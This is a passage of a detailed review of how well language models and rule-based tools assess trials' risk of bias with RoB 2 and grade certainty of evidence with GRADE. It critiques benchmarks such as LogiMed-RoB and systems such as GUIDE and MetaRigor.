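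The survey also found that the studies' authors claimed the model did better than some alternative in 65% of tasks and was ready for practical use in 48%. They qualified nearly all the claims of readiness (93%) and worded about two thirds of all claims weakly. But readers often can't check whether even these cautious claims are justified.

### Newer models

A study's publication date is a poor guide to the age of the model it tested. The study by Lai, Lin and Liu came out about 19 months after its last run, and Gandhi's came out 14 months after. Most of the results above therefore describe models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since outperformed on many other tasks.

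Language models may be getting better at judging risk of bias. On Nagao and Kawakita's 180 trials, ChatGPT-5 matched 60% to 62% of the overall ratings, with a κ of 0.36 to 0.40, while ChatGPT-4o matched 45% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43%. This is better evidence than a comparison across studies, because the models rated the same trials with the same prompt. Across studies, the trend is unclear. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026) cites κ values for the overall RoB 2 rating of 0.16 for ChatGPT-4 on 157 trials and 0.24 for ChatGPT-4o on 100. A later test on 61 trials in newborn babies found a κ of 0.43. All three values are higher than the 0.06 for the newer o3 in Nyrhi's study.

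Tests of 2026 models are scarce. Adam and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 in January 2026. It matched the human consensus rating in 51% of cases, fewer than GPT-5-mini did. But its rating was on the same side of the line between low and high risk as the consensus in 96% of cases, against 92% for GPT-5-mini. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) included Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, but they mainly measured whether its answers followed RoB 2's rules.

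In *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, Balan, Graham and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, along with two slightly older versions, to draft RoB 2 ratings for a review. The combined drafts agreed with the two human reviewers on 76% of domain ratings and 80% of overall ratings, but the review included only five studies, so 80% is four out of five. Two of the five had no control group, and the reviewers had decided in advance to rate them as high risk in two domains.

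As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of a 2026 model's overall RoB 2 judgements with human ones on a large set of trials. Gonzalez, Miranda Olmedo and colleagues (2026) have registered a plan for one, *Comparing Large Language Models for Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*. They intend to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.4 on 350 trials, each from a different Cochrane review, and planned to start collecting data in September 2026. Under the plan, a model needs a weighted κ of at least 0.40 to qualify as an additional reviewer. To qualify for screening for high-risk trials, it must flag at least 80% of them and be at least five times as likely to flag a high-risk trial as any other.

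## Whether a correct rating shows sound appraisal

A model can give a trial the same overall rating as Cochrane's reviewers while disagreeing with them about the trial's flaws. In the study by Lai, Lin and Liu, o3-mini-high matched the reviewers' overall rating for 23 of 29 trials on its first run and 25 on its second, so it matched on both runs for at least 19. But it matched every domain rating on both runs for only seven. For at least 12 trials, then, the model matched the overall rating twice but disagreed with the reviewers about at least one domain on at least one run.

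This hardly matters to someone who only wants overall ratings for those 29 trials, but it matters a lot if the past agreement is taken as a reason to trust the model on new trials. A model that rates every unblinded trial as high risk will do well on trials in which patients score their own pain, and badly on trials that count deaths. Reviewers also need to know which fault a trial has, because they can ask the researchers for missing data but can't blind a finished trial.

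### One trial through the chain

Suppose 200 people with knee pain get either exercise classes or usual care, and the outcome is their self-reported pain after three months. A fifth have no recorded score. A model answers RoB 2's signalling questions and then gives its own judgement for each domain.

| Domain | The model's answers | Judgement under RoB 2's rules | The model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
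| Randomisation | Random, hidden, groups alike | Low | Low |
| Deviations from the intended interventions | Patients and staff knew the groups, but the trial caused no deviations and the analysis was appropriate | Low | Low |
| Missing data | Much is missing, nothing shows that this was harmless, and people in pain probably dropped out more | High | Some concerns |
| Measurement | Patients knew their group, and this probably affected their scores | High | High |
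| Selection of the result | Followed the plan, with one scale and one analysis | Low | Low |
| Overall | | High | High |

The model's judgement on missing data contradicts its own answers. The overall rating is still right, because it follows the worst domain and measurement is at high risk anyway.

Suppose the researchers also timed how fast people walk, using a tester who did not know which group each person was in, and the same people were missing. The risk of bias from measurement is low for this outcome. If the model makes the same mistake about missing data, its overall rating will be "some concerns" when it should be "high risk".

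### What LogiMed-RoB measures

Huang, Tang and colleagues built the LogiMed-RoB benchmark, published in September 2026, to catch this kind of mistake. It has 14,820 queries about 860 trials, in two parts that use different trials. The RoB 2 part covers 626 results from 201 trials, with 22 signalling questions for each result. The RoB 1 part has 1,048 ratings from 659 trials, along with the sentences that human assessors gave to justify them.

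The RoB 2 part has four measures:

- Conditional answers. Ten of the 22 questions apply only after certain earlier answers. The score is the share of these that the model marks "not applicable" exactly when it should.
- Domain judgements. This is the share of domains in which the model's judgement is the one that the rules derive from its own answers.
- Overall judgement. This is the share of results for which the overall judgement equals the worst domain judgement.
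- End-to-end consistency. This is the share of results with no slip on any of the other three.

None of these four measures compares the model with a human, so a model that misread every trial could score 100% on all of them if it was consistent.

In the RoB 1 part, the model picks sentences from a numbered list as its evidence and then gives a rating. The benchmark measures how well its choice matches the assessors' choice:

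overlap J = (sentences both chose) / (sentences either chose)

Huang, Tang and colleagues call a correct rating with J below 0.8 a "blind guess" and report such ratings as a share of all items. Their "reasoning failure" rate is the share of incorrect ratings among items with J of at least 0.8.

The table gives the results for all ten models, in percent. Baichuan M2 and M3 are medical models.

| Model | Conditional answers | Domain judgements | Overall judgement | End to end | Wrong rating despite matching evidence |
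|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9 | 87.6 | 99.6 | 45.1 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9 | 83.9 | 94.2 | 38.4 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 96.2 | 23.8 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| Baichuan M3 | 94.0 | 72.6 | 99.3 | 11.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 51.4 | 99.4 | 1.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0 | 61.5 | 99.8 | 1.3 | 22.4 |
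| Baichuan M2 | 85.9 | 56.9 | 99.8 | 0.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2 | 60.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 27.2 |

### Why the end-to-end scores are so low

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.88% on conditional answers, but this is less impressive than it looks because the prompt printed the condition next to each question. The model was consistent from end to end in only 45.13% of cases, but a single error anywhere fails the whole assessment.

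If errors were independent, a model that answers each conditional question correctly 98.88% of the time would answer all ten correctly in about 89% of assessments (0.9888¹⁰), as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Its domain judgements fitted its answers 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time. The product of these rates is 47%, which matches the share of assessments in which all five judgements fitted. The 58% is for deviations from the intended interventions, and without that domain the product would be 81%. Most of the drop therefore comes from one domain, so it is important that the benchmark's rules for that domain are correct.

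A correct rating may not show sound appraisal. Huang, Tang and colleagues give an example of a contradictory domain judgement in which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that patients and staff knew the group assignments, that the trial caused no deviations, and that the analysis was appropriate. The model rated the domain as low risk, which they mark as an error because they say the rules require "some concerns". But in the official guidance by Higgins and colleagues, these answers lead to "low risk", as in the knee trial above.

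If the scoring code contains the same mistake, the benchmark penalised models for following RoB 2 correctly on many unblinded trials. But the mistake could be confined to the example. For seven of the eight models with published figures, the ratings that the code derived from the model's answers in this domain matched the published ratings better than the model's own judgements did. A faulty rule should have made the match worse, unless the human reviewers also tended to mark down unblinded trials.

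The paper's other two examples of broken rules are doubtful too. In the first, the model answered "no information" when asked whether there was evidence that missing data had not biased the result, and went on to the next question. Huang, Tang and colleagues think it should have stopped. The official form does not offer "no information" for that question. An assessor who knows of no such evidence answers "no" and goes on, as the model did. In the second, the model rated four domains as "some concerns" and the trial as high risk overall, which the guidance sometimes allows.

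RoB 2 also lets assessors depart from the proposed judgements. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) tells assessors to override a proposal of "high risk" if the problems are not serious enough to justify that rating for the result as a whole. LogiMed-RoB counts any departure as a failure, and the output format in its examples has no place for a reason at the domain level.

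Nobody audited human raters in the same way, so we can't tell whether a person would do better than 45%. Someone who contradicts their own answers in one domain judgement out of 20 would be consistent in all five domains only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). People can also look up RoB 2's decision tables. The prompts that Huang, Tang and colleagues published explain the signalling questions but do not include those tables, so the models had to rely on their training for the rules.

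### Whether the quoted evidence supports the rating

The evidence part of the benchmark compares the models' ratings with those of human assessors. Even when a model quoted sentences that closely matched the assessors', its rating was wrong in 18.63% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 40.05% for Baichuan M2. Huang, Tang and colleagues treat this as a failure to reason from evidence to conclusion.

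That is probably part of it, but their own example allows another explanation. For a trial of the diabetes drug vildagliptin, the model and the assessors both picked a sentence that described the study as open-label (unblinded). The model rated the risk from lack of blinding as high, and the assessors rated it low. The assessors were probably right, since the trial measured cells in the blood, which a patient's expectations can hardly change. But that reason is not in the sentence they quoted.

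In a further test, one model received only the sentences the assessors had quoted. Its accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 64.2% when it received the surrounding passage and had to pick the evidence itself. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it fits the idea that the quotes leave out facts the assessors used.

The "blind guess" rates, from 31.58% to 48.28%, are much weaker evidence of bad reasoning. If the assessors quoted three sentences or fewer, only an exact match reaches an overlap of 0.8. A model that picks the one right sentence and adds another gets 0.5. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rises from 3.1% at a cut-off of 0.1 to 46.5% at 0.9. It rises because a higher cut-off moves more right answers into the "guess" category, while the model's answers stay the same. Huang, Tang and colleagues instead read the rise as growing reliance on what the model learned in training.

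Their example of a blind guess is a trial of treatments for bullous pemphigoid, a blistering skin disease. When asked about missing data, the model cited sentences on how the researchers filled in missing values and which patients they analysed. The sentence in the reference standard is about how many patients to recruit. The model's evidence is more relevant, but its correct rating still counts as a guess.

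Guessing would also fairly often be right. The published accuracy figures imply that 751 of the 1,048 ratings, or 72%, were "low risk", so a model that always answered "low risk" would have scored higher than the 64.2% above.

The blind guess rate can also fall even when the quotes don't improve. When Huang, Tang and colleagues had three models reason step by step and check each candidate sentence, the rate fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, but the overlap between the models' quotes and the assessors' quotes rose for one model and fell for the other two. The reasoning failure rate fell by only 2 to 3 points for two models and rose by 2 for the third.

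### How often the right label contradicts the model's answers

Huang, Tang and colleagues report that most of the stronger models' domain errors are right labels with wrong steps. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they count 635 domain judgements that matched the published rating although the model's own answers led to a different one, and 170 that didn't match it although the model's answers led to it. These counts can't be correct as described, because they add up to 805 contradictions between the model's answers and its judgements, and the domain score of 87.6% allows only about 343.

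The paper's other figures imply that at most 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct direct judgements contradicted its own answers. Ratings derived by applying the rules to those answers matched the published domain ratings 70.8% of the time, and the model's direct judgements matched them 67.9% of the time. The derived rating was therefore the only correct one more often than the direct judgement was, by 2.9 points. These two kinds of case together can make up at most 12.4% of judgements, the share that contradicted the answers. So the direct judgement alone was right in at most about 4.75% of cases, which is 7% of the model's correct judgements. The same calculation gives a limit of 36% for Qwen3 32B.

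On these figures, the best model tested fairly rarely gives a correct label that contradicts its own answers, but weak models may do so often. The calculation misses cases where a model misreads the trial but still gives answers consistent with a correct label. LogiMed-RoB can't detect these cases because it doesn't compare the models' signalling answers with human ones. Newer models have come out since these ten were tested.

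### Applying the rules in code

Software can remove contradictions of this kind by deriving the judgements from the model's answers. Huang, Tang and colleagues compared this method with the direct judgements of eight models and summarised the gain in accuracy as 2% to 24%. These figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out two models that gained almost nothing.

| Model | Direct judgement matched published rating | Rules applied to the model's answers | Gain (points) |
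|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34.9% | 58.4% | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 57.7% | 20.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.4% | 66.6% | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 66.2% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2% | 69.1% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 70.8% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 51.5% | 0.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 55.4% | 55.5% | 0.1 |

The weakest models gain the most, and even the best combination disagrees with the published rating in 29% of cases. Code can correct a wrong inference, but not a misreading of a trial or the use of a different standard.

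Huang, Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Besides the large gain for deviations from the intended interventions, applying the rules raised agreement with their panel on measurement from 76% to 85%, but did not change agreement on randomisation or missing data. For the 20 trials on the effect of sticking to the treatment, agreement on the overall rating rose from 70% to 90%, but the panel had rated all of them as high risk. The researchers had removed the "not applicable" option from their prompt because the model overused it. Software can also decide which questions to skip.

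Fixed code can't make a justified exception. A review team could use the code to produce a proposed rating and have the model, or a person, write a justification for any override.

### Whether models have seen the published ratings

A model could also reach the right rating by remembering it. LogiMed-RoB uses only public documents, and Huang, Tang and colleagues did not test for memorisation. Some of LogiMed-RoB's ratings come from RoBBR, an earlier public dataset that pairs each trial's full text with its published rating. *G3PO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), uses 906 such items from Cochrane reviews and 2,489 from other reviews. Training data can therefore include published ratings already matched to the trial text.

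Outsiders usually can't check what a model was trained on. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), which used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to extract information from 536 papers, notes this about OpenAI's models. It argues that memorisation was probably not the main reason for the models' scores, because they did worst on items that needed judgement, where remembering a paper's text helps least. The argument is weaker for risk of bias, because Cochrane publishes the judgements themselves and a model could have memorised them.

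Still, the low scores in this field are decent evidence against widespread recall. Several models agreed with Cochrane's ratings barely better than chance, which would not have happened if they had remembered and used those ratings. The apparent typing error that Lai, Lin and Liu found in one Cochrane rating adds a little evidence, because a model reciting the wrong ratings would repeat them, while anyone judging from the trial itself would be unlikely to. For missing data, o3-mini-high disagreed with the faulty rating on both runs. For deviations from the intended interventions, it disagreed once and agreed once, which looks more like chance than memory.

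Memorisation can be tested for directly. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model only a paper's reference and main claim and asked it for the effect size. The researchers flagged a paper as possibly memorised if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure, and their results largely held up. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tests for memorised, outdated medical knowledge with questions built from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, but the questions cover the reviews' conclusions, not their ratings of single trials.

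A tester could check whether a model remembers Cochrane's risk-of-bias ratings by giving it the citation and the outcome, but not the article, and asking for Cochrane's rating in each domain. To show that it remembers them, the model would have to score higher than it would by always giving the most common rating, and preferably also do better on ratings published before its training ended than on later ones. There seems to be no published test of this kind for RoB 2.

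## Rating the certainty of a whole body of evidence by machine

A model needs the article, and ideally the protocol, to judge one trial with RoB 2. Rating a whole body of evidence with GRADE also requires it to pick the right result from every trial, combine the results, choose a threshold and decide how much each flaw matters for the outcome being rated. Small error rates at each of these steps add up, as they do across RoB 2's domains.

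A model can even pick the wrong result from a trial. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent handled SELECT2, a trial of removing blood clots from the brains of people with large strokes. The question was about deaths within 90 days (68 of 177 patients with the procedure, 71 of 171 without it), but the agent used deaths in hospital (42 of 178 and 44 of 174). Both sets of figures give a risk ratio of 0.93, but the 90-day figures mean 31 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients and the hospital figures mean 17 fewer. If these were pooled results and the smallest reduction that mattered was 20 per 1,000, the mistake would make an important benefit look unimportant.

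A rater also has to look at all the studies together to judge how much a flaw matters. If flawed trials report larger effects than sound ones, the same flaw appears as both risk of bias and inconsistency, and a rater who lowers the grade for each may count it twice.

Some of GRADE's domains, such as inconsistency and publication bias, apply only to a set of studies. The prompt for *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for psychiatric brain imaging, nevertheless instructs a model to rate both for a single study. A model can do this, and the result will look like a GRADE rating even though those two entries have no meaning.

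### Programs that follow fixed rules

Researchers began automating parts of GRADE years before ChatGPT appeared. In *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (2015), Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues tested a semi-automated tool built on networks of linked probabilities. They hoped it would help raters agree, particularly less experienced ones.

A more recent program, URSE, grades systematic reviews of randomised trials with an algorithm designed to make GRADE more objective. According to *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), URSE gave the same grade as human evaluators for 63.2% of 115 Cochrane reviews, with a κ of 0.44. It was 97% accurate for the number of participants, which it uses as a proxy for imprecision, 90% for I² and 73% for risk of bias. It was 98% accurate for the quality of the review itself, which it scores with the AMSTAR checklist.

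Multiplying the four accuracies gives 62%, almost the same as the overall agreement. Errors in these inputs, mostly about risk of bias, could therefore explain nearly all the wrong grades. The match may be partly luck, since some errors cancel out and others don't affect the grade. URSE also simplifies GRADE. It uses the number of participants, which doesn't show whether the confidence interval crosses a threshold, and the quality of the review, which can be high even when the trials are bad and the evidence is weak.

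With better inputs, rules can come much closer to people's grades. In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) wrote decision rules for two living network meta-analyses, which researchers keep updating as new trials appear. The rules covered study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency in 374 direct comparisons between treatments. The automated ratings always matched the reviewers' consensus for comparisons with only one study. For those with more, they matched for 99% to 100% of the domain ratings and 96% of the overall ratings.

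This was an easy task, though. Of the 374 comparisons, 292 had only one study, so there were no results to combine or inconsistency to judge. Agreement was 96% on the other 82, so the reviewers changed about three overall ratings. People had already done the harder work. They supplied the risk-of-bias ratings for each study, and two reviewers agreed on how well each study fitted the question. The raters then confirmed or changed the program's suggestions, and seeing these first makes agreement more likely. The study shows that rules can reproduce the last steps of grading once people have made the earlier judgements, but it provides little evidence that a machine could make those judgements itself.

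The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the method, is also starting with rules. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's official tool, GRADErater, which is still in development. The project's seven principles are compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, the use of decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement. The developers wrote rules for each domain from official GRADE sources, for ordinary and network meta-analyses, and GRADE experts validated them. The team is now evaluating the rules and interface of a first version, and will revise it before asking the Working Group for formal approval.

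GRADErater's developers plan to add generative AI later, along with versions in other languages and a link to GRADEpro, existing software for preparing GRADE tables. The programme of Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop* also lists GRADErater separately from projects that use language models, such as one that helps guideline panels choose questions and outcomes. Building the rules first lets experts inspect and correct them one at a time. But the developers will have to keep revising them, because GRADE's guidance changes. For example, *GRADE Certainty Ratings* replaces an earlier way of classifying thresholds that had confused some users. There appear to be no published figures yet on how often GRADErater's ratings match those of experts.

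### Language models that assign the grade

Few researchers have had a language model assign GRADE ratings, although this is the most direct test of whether models can grade the strength of evidence. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of 12 tools, found by searching ten databases up to February 2025. Nine of the studies tested RobotReviewer, an older program that judges risk of bias. Only three of the tools grade a body of evidence, and the studies of ChatGPT, Claude and similar models all tested other tasks, such as applying the risk-of-bias tool RoB 2.

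The best evidence since then comes from two systems published in October and November 2026. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared its system's ratings with those of NICE, a British body that publishes treatment guidelines. The main test covered 300 evidence profiles across 12 review questions about eye diseases. The system started from the studies and data in NICE's own reviews, so it did not have to find them.

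GPT-4.1 alone gave the same certainty rating as NICE 68.8% of the time (95% interval 62.7% to 74.8%). In the full system, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 rated the evidence separately and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. This system agreed with NICE 86.1% of the time (81.4% to 91.0%), and 82.2% of the time on 20 further questions from four other specialties.

The 86% is thus a result for people and models together. Lin and colleagues removed the specialists and the second model at the same time, so how much the specialists contributed is also unclear. The specialists may have remembered some of NICE's ratings. Lin and colleagues excluded them from the final discussion of recommendations in these tests because they might already know NICE's recommendations, but let them help rate certainty.

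GPT-4.1 may also have seen NICE's ratings during training. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues ran the system on six questions from guidelines published after both models came out. The system had to find its own studies for these questions, and its selection differed slightly from NICE's, which made the certainty ratings hard to compare. So the test did not settle whether having seen NICE's ratings in training had helped the system grade the evidence.

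Agreement with NICE was lowest for risk of bias, at 69.5% for GPT-4.1 alone and 82.8% for the full system. The full system's agreement was 88.8% for inconsistency, 90.2% for indirectness and 92.2% for imprecision. GPT-4.1 often rated a trial's assignments as properly hidden just because the article contained the word "sealed", whereas the specialists identified which details were missing.

Lin and colleagues also used GUIDE to update a NICE review of lens implants for cataract surgery, with 27 studies. The two models disagreed on only 6 of 291 ratings across the bodies of evidence, all of them about indirectness. Appraising the evidence took 47 minutes of computing and about 25 minutes of the specialists' time. A separate team working without GUIDE took eight hours and gave broadly similar ratings. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence of accuracy, because both can make the same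 mistake, and then nobody is alerted. This happened when GUIDE extracted data for the 12 eye questions, where all the remaining errors were missing numbers that the system had not flagged for the specialists.

Xie and colleagues tested newer systems on one analysis from each of 100 reviews. The systems included Codex CLI and OpenHands CLI, which are general-purpose AI agents, and meta-pipe, which is built for meta-analysis. Each system received the risk-of-bias results and the statistics, and had to judge the five domains and decide how many levels to lower the certainty rating in total. Two researchers produced the reference ratings.

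| System | Domain ratings matched | Total levels matched | Average error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 80.2% | 55% | 0.41 |
| MetaRigor without its explicit task instructions | 70.6% | 45% | 0.45 |
| MetaRigor with the model applying rules instead of the program | 68.8% | 46% | 0.60 |
| Codex CLI | 62.2% | 45% | 0.59 |
| OpenHands CLI | 60.6% | 35% | 0.73 |
| meta-pipe | 57.8% | 31% | 0.99 |

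MetaRigor graded slightly better than its 55% match rate suggests. Xie and colleagues counted analyses with no usable total as mismatches but left them out of the average error. A wrong total is off by at least one level, so 45 wrong totals out of 100 would give an average error of at least 0.45. The reported average was 0.41, so at least seven analyses had no usable total, and MetaRigor matched at least 59% of those that did. By the same reasoning, at least 19 analyses had no usable total when MetaRigor ran without its task instructions, so much of the drop in its match rate may come from missing answers rather than worse grading.

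The test also supplied MetaRigor with risk-of-bias ratings. When it had to judge risk of bias itself, its overall RoB 2 ratings matched the reference for only 20 of 32 results, so its grades would probably be worse in practice. In seven reviews where each system had to extract the data, appraise the evidence and write the report, MetaRigor got 72% of the reference facts right and the next best system got 61%, but these facts cover much more than grades.

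The two researchers gave the same rating 94.5% of the time before they discussed their disagreements. Most human GRADE raters agree much less than this, which suggests that the two shared detailed instructions. A system that matches their ratings may be good at following those instructions, but another panel could grade the evidence differently.

The studies that reported 68.8% and 55% used different reviews, reference ratings and measures, and neither corrects its percentages for chance. Their results therefore don't show that GPT-4.1 grades evidence better than newer models.

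A related experiment suggests that models tend to give weak studies too much weight. Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind systematic reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'. Unlike the experts, none of the models discounted low quality findings enough. Larger models were not consistently better, and extra training on medical knowledge reduced accuracy. The experiment tested the models' conclusions rather than their grading of evidence, and newer models may do better.

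No published study appears to have tested a language model on grading a network meta-analysis. Semi-automated tools don't always save much time on this task. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, the median time per network ranged from 150 to 330 minutes with the semi-automated CINeMA and from 160 to 481 minutes with GRADE.

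### How MetaRigor divides the work

In MetaRigor, the model rates risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias. A program rates imprecision by checking the confidence interval and the number of patients against set limits. The program also restricts how many levels the model may take off the certainty rating in total. The total must be at least the largest number that any one domain requires and at most the sum of what all five domains allow, capped at three.

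Suppose that risk of bias and imprecision each require taking off one level, inconsistency is borderline and allows zero or one, and there are no other problems. The model must then take off between one and three levels in total, so it can choose moderate, low or very low certainty, depending on how far it treats the faults as overlapping. The limits prevent absurd grades but leave most of the decision to the model. Xie and colleagues did not separately measure how well it makes this choice.

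The program seems to matter a lot. When the model applied the program's rules itself, 57 fewer of the 500 domain ratings matched the reference. Imprecision is the only domain the program decides, and it accounts for only 100 of the 500 ratings. Unless ratings in the other domains also got worse, the model must have been much worse than the program at applying simple numerical limits. But the program would have matched the reference ratings almost automatically if the researchers who made them followed the same written limits.

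### Fixed rules or judgement in context

Fixed rules always give the same grade for the same inputs, and anyone who disagrees with a grade can find the rule or input responsible. Critics hold that GRADE depends on judgement in context, and URSE's own developers argue against full automation for this reason.

Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, makes a similar argument from experience. His group is building an AI tool to rate certainty under Core GRADE for comparisons of two treatments. He reports that a reviewer still has to specify and check a great deal, including:

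- the question itself
- the source of the baseline risk
- the threshold and, if it is the smallest effect that matters, its size for every outcome
- whether an estimate is so close to zero that reviewers should rate their certainty of "little or no effect" instead
- whether the meta-analysis assumes one true effect in all the trials or lets it vary between them
- how much of the weight high-risk trials must carry before they count as dominating the evidence
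- which groups of patients to compare, and which group is likely to benefit more.

Guyatt wants the tool to justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them. He thinks even the most advanced models are still far from being able to turn evidence into recommendations, a step that also involves values, costs and fairness.

Fixed rules can cover much of this list. A reviewer can decide in advance that high-risk trials dominate when they carry more than 65% of the weight, and a program can then apply that limit to every outcome. The reviewer still uses judgement, but only once, before seeing the results. Other items are harder to settle beforehand. For example, whether omicron made the older covid-19 trials too indirect depended on facts that nobody could have written into a rule in 2020.

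Rules can also be consistently wrong. In the heart attack example, a program with the 65% limit would lower the certainty rating for any benefit because of the flawed trials, even though their results agreed exactly with those of the sound ones. Every team that used the program would get the same poor answer. Human oversight helps only if reviewers notice such cases and feel free to overrule the program.

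The dispute depends partly on whether reviewers make grades more accurate when they depart from the rules, or only less consistent. Kamso's reviewers changed very few ratings, which could mean that context seldom matters once the study-level ratings are settled, or that people tend to accept suggestions. Having a second team grade the same comparisons without seeing the suggestions would help separate these explanations. To find out which grades are more accurate, researchers would also have to check both the program's and the reviewers' grades against later large trials, which nobody seems to have done.

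### Who could do which step

The studies support the following division of work, though the evidence for some steps is thin.

| Step | Best done by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking intervals and patient numbers against stated limits | Fixed rules | MetaRigor's agreement fell when the model took over the program's rules |
| Turning ratings of studies into a proposed grade | Fixed rules | Rules matched 96% to 100% of the consensus ratings in the study by Kamso and colleagues |
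| Judging each trial's risk of bias | Model, with a person checking | GPT-4.1 alone agreed with NICE on 70% of judgements, and two models with specialists on 83% |
| Judging whether the trials fit the question | Model drafts, person decides | In the cataract update, the models disagreed only on this domain when grading the bodies of evidence |
| Looking for unpublished trials | Unclear | URSE and GUIDE report no results for publication bias |
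| Deciding whether two faults are really one | Model suggests, person decides | No separate test |
| Choosing the question, baseline risk and threshold | Person | Guyatt's experience, and the fact that thresholds depend on values |

No experiment shows that people choose better thresholds than models do, but choosing a threshold is a value judgment. A model could still help by looking up research on the smallest difference that patients notice and by showing how the grade would change with other thresholds.

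This division saves time on the routine steps but still requires an expert. Guyatt expects automated grading to succeed only with major input from someone who understands GRADE deeply. That makes it less useful to inexperienced reviewers, whom Llewellyn and colleagues most hoped to help.

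## Whether the grades models state track the evidence

People who ask a chatbot about a treatment rarely supply the studies, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether models can state the strength of evidence under these conditions and found that their grades were no better than chance. However, the labels that counted as correct were so unusual that a panel of experts would probably have failed too.

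### Asking 22 models for a grade

Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short medical claims from six public sources and labelled 20,611 as having high, moderate, low or very low support. The 22 models tested were all open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They had from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Six were medical models and four had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Each model was given a claim without its studies and had to answer with one of the four grades. One version of the prompt had no examples and the other had eight, two for each grade.

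Without examples, six models didn't follow the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade, so Tayebi Arasteh left them out. The median accuracy of the other 16 was 22.2%. With examples, the median was 21.8%. Picking grades at random would give 25%.

These percentages depend a lot on how often a model gives each grade. Of the 3,093 test claims, 77 were labelled "high", 761 "moderate", 1,501 "low" and 754 "very low". A model that always answered "high" would score 2.5%, and one that always answered "low" would score 48.5% (though the study's rules would have excluded it). A model that ignored the claims and answered "moderate" 60% of the time, "high" 30% and "low" 10% would score about 20%. The models did favour particular grades, which seem to have changed with the prompt.

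A rank correlation avoids this problem because it measures only whether claims with higher labels tended to get higher stated grades. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The median was −0.034 without examples and 0.075 with them, so the stated grades were almost unrelated to the labels.

### Reading a grade from the activations

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, which each of its layers revises. The activations at the last word of a claim can carry information about the whole claim. Tayebi Arasteh recorded these activations and trained a linear classifier to predict the claim's labelled grade from them. The classifier computes a total for each grade by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results, then picks the grade with the highest total. It learned its weights from 14,425 labelled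 claims, while the language model stayed unchanged.

The classifier matched the label for a median of 47.1% of the test claims across models, more than twice the rate for the stated grades. Its median AUROC was 71.8%, where 50% is chance. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that they do not express.

The 47% is below the 48.5% that always answering "low" would score. The classifier clearly beat that baseline for only two of the 22 models. The AUROC is better evidence of a signal, because a constant answer gets 50% on it. However, the study's own checks suggest that the signal comes mostly from wording. A much simpler classifier, based only on how often words and letter sequences occurred in each claim, reached 78.9% without a language model. Adding the activations lowered its score by 5.6 points.

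The signal also carried over poorly to new grading systems and topics. A classifier trained on claims from two of the three grading systems scored 52.0% on the third, which is chance. On medical topics not seen in training, the median score was 58.0%, and scores ranged from 38.7% for excessive drinking to 100% for heart disease. The high scores occurred when nearly all the claims on a topic came from one source. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the highest AUROC, which would be odd if the classifier were detecting an ability to judge evidence.

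The comparison with the stated grades is also uneven, because the classifier learned the labels from thousands of examples and the models were given at most eight. The word counter beat the stated grades too, although it contains no language model. So the gap does not show that the models encoded the grades internally but failed to state them.

Tayebi Arasteh also tried to use the signal directly by pushing six models' activations towards "high" or "low" as they wrote. This changed the certainty the models expressed no more than pushing them in random directions did.

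### What the labels measure

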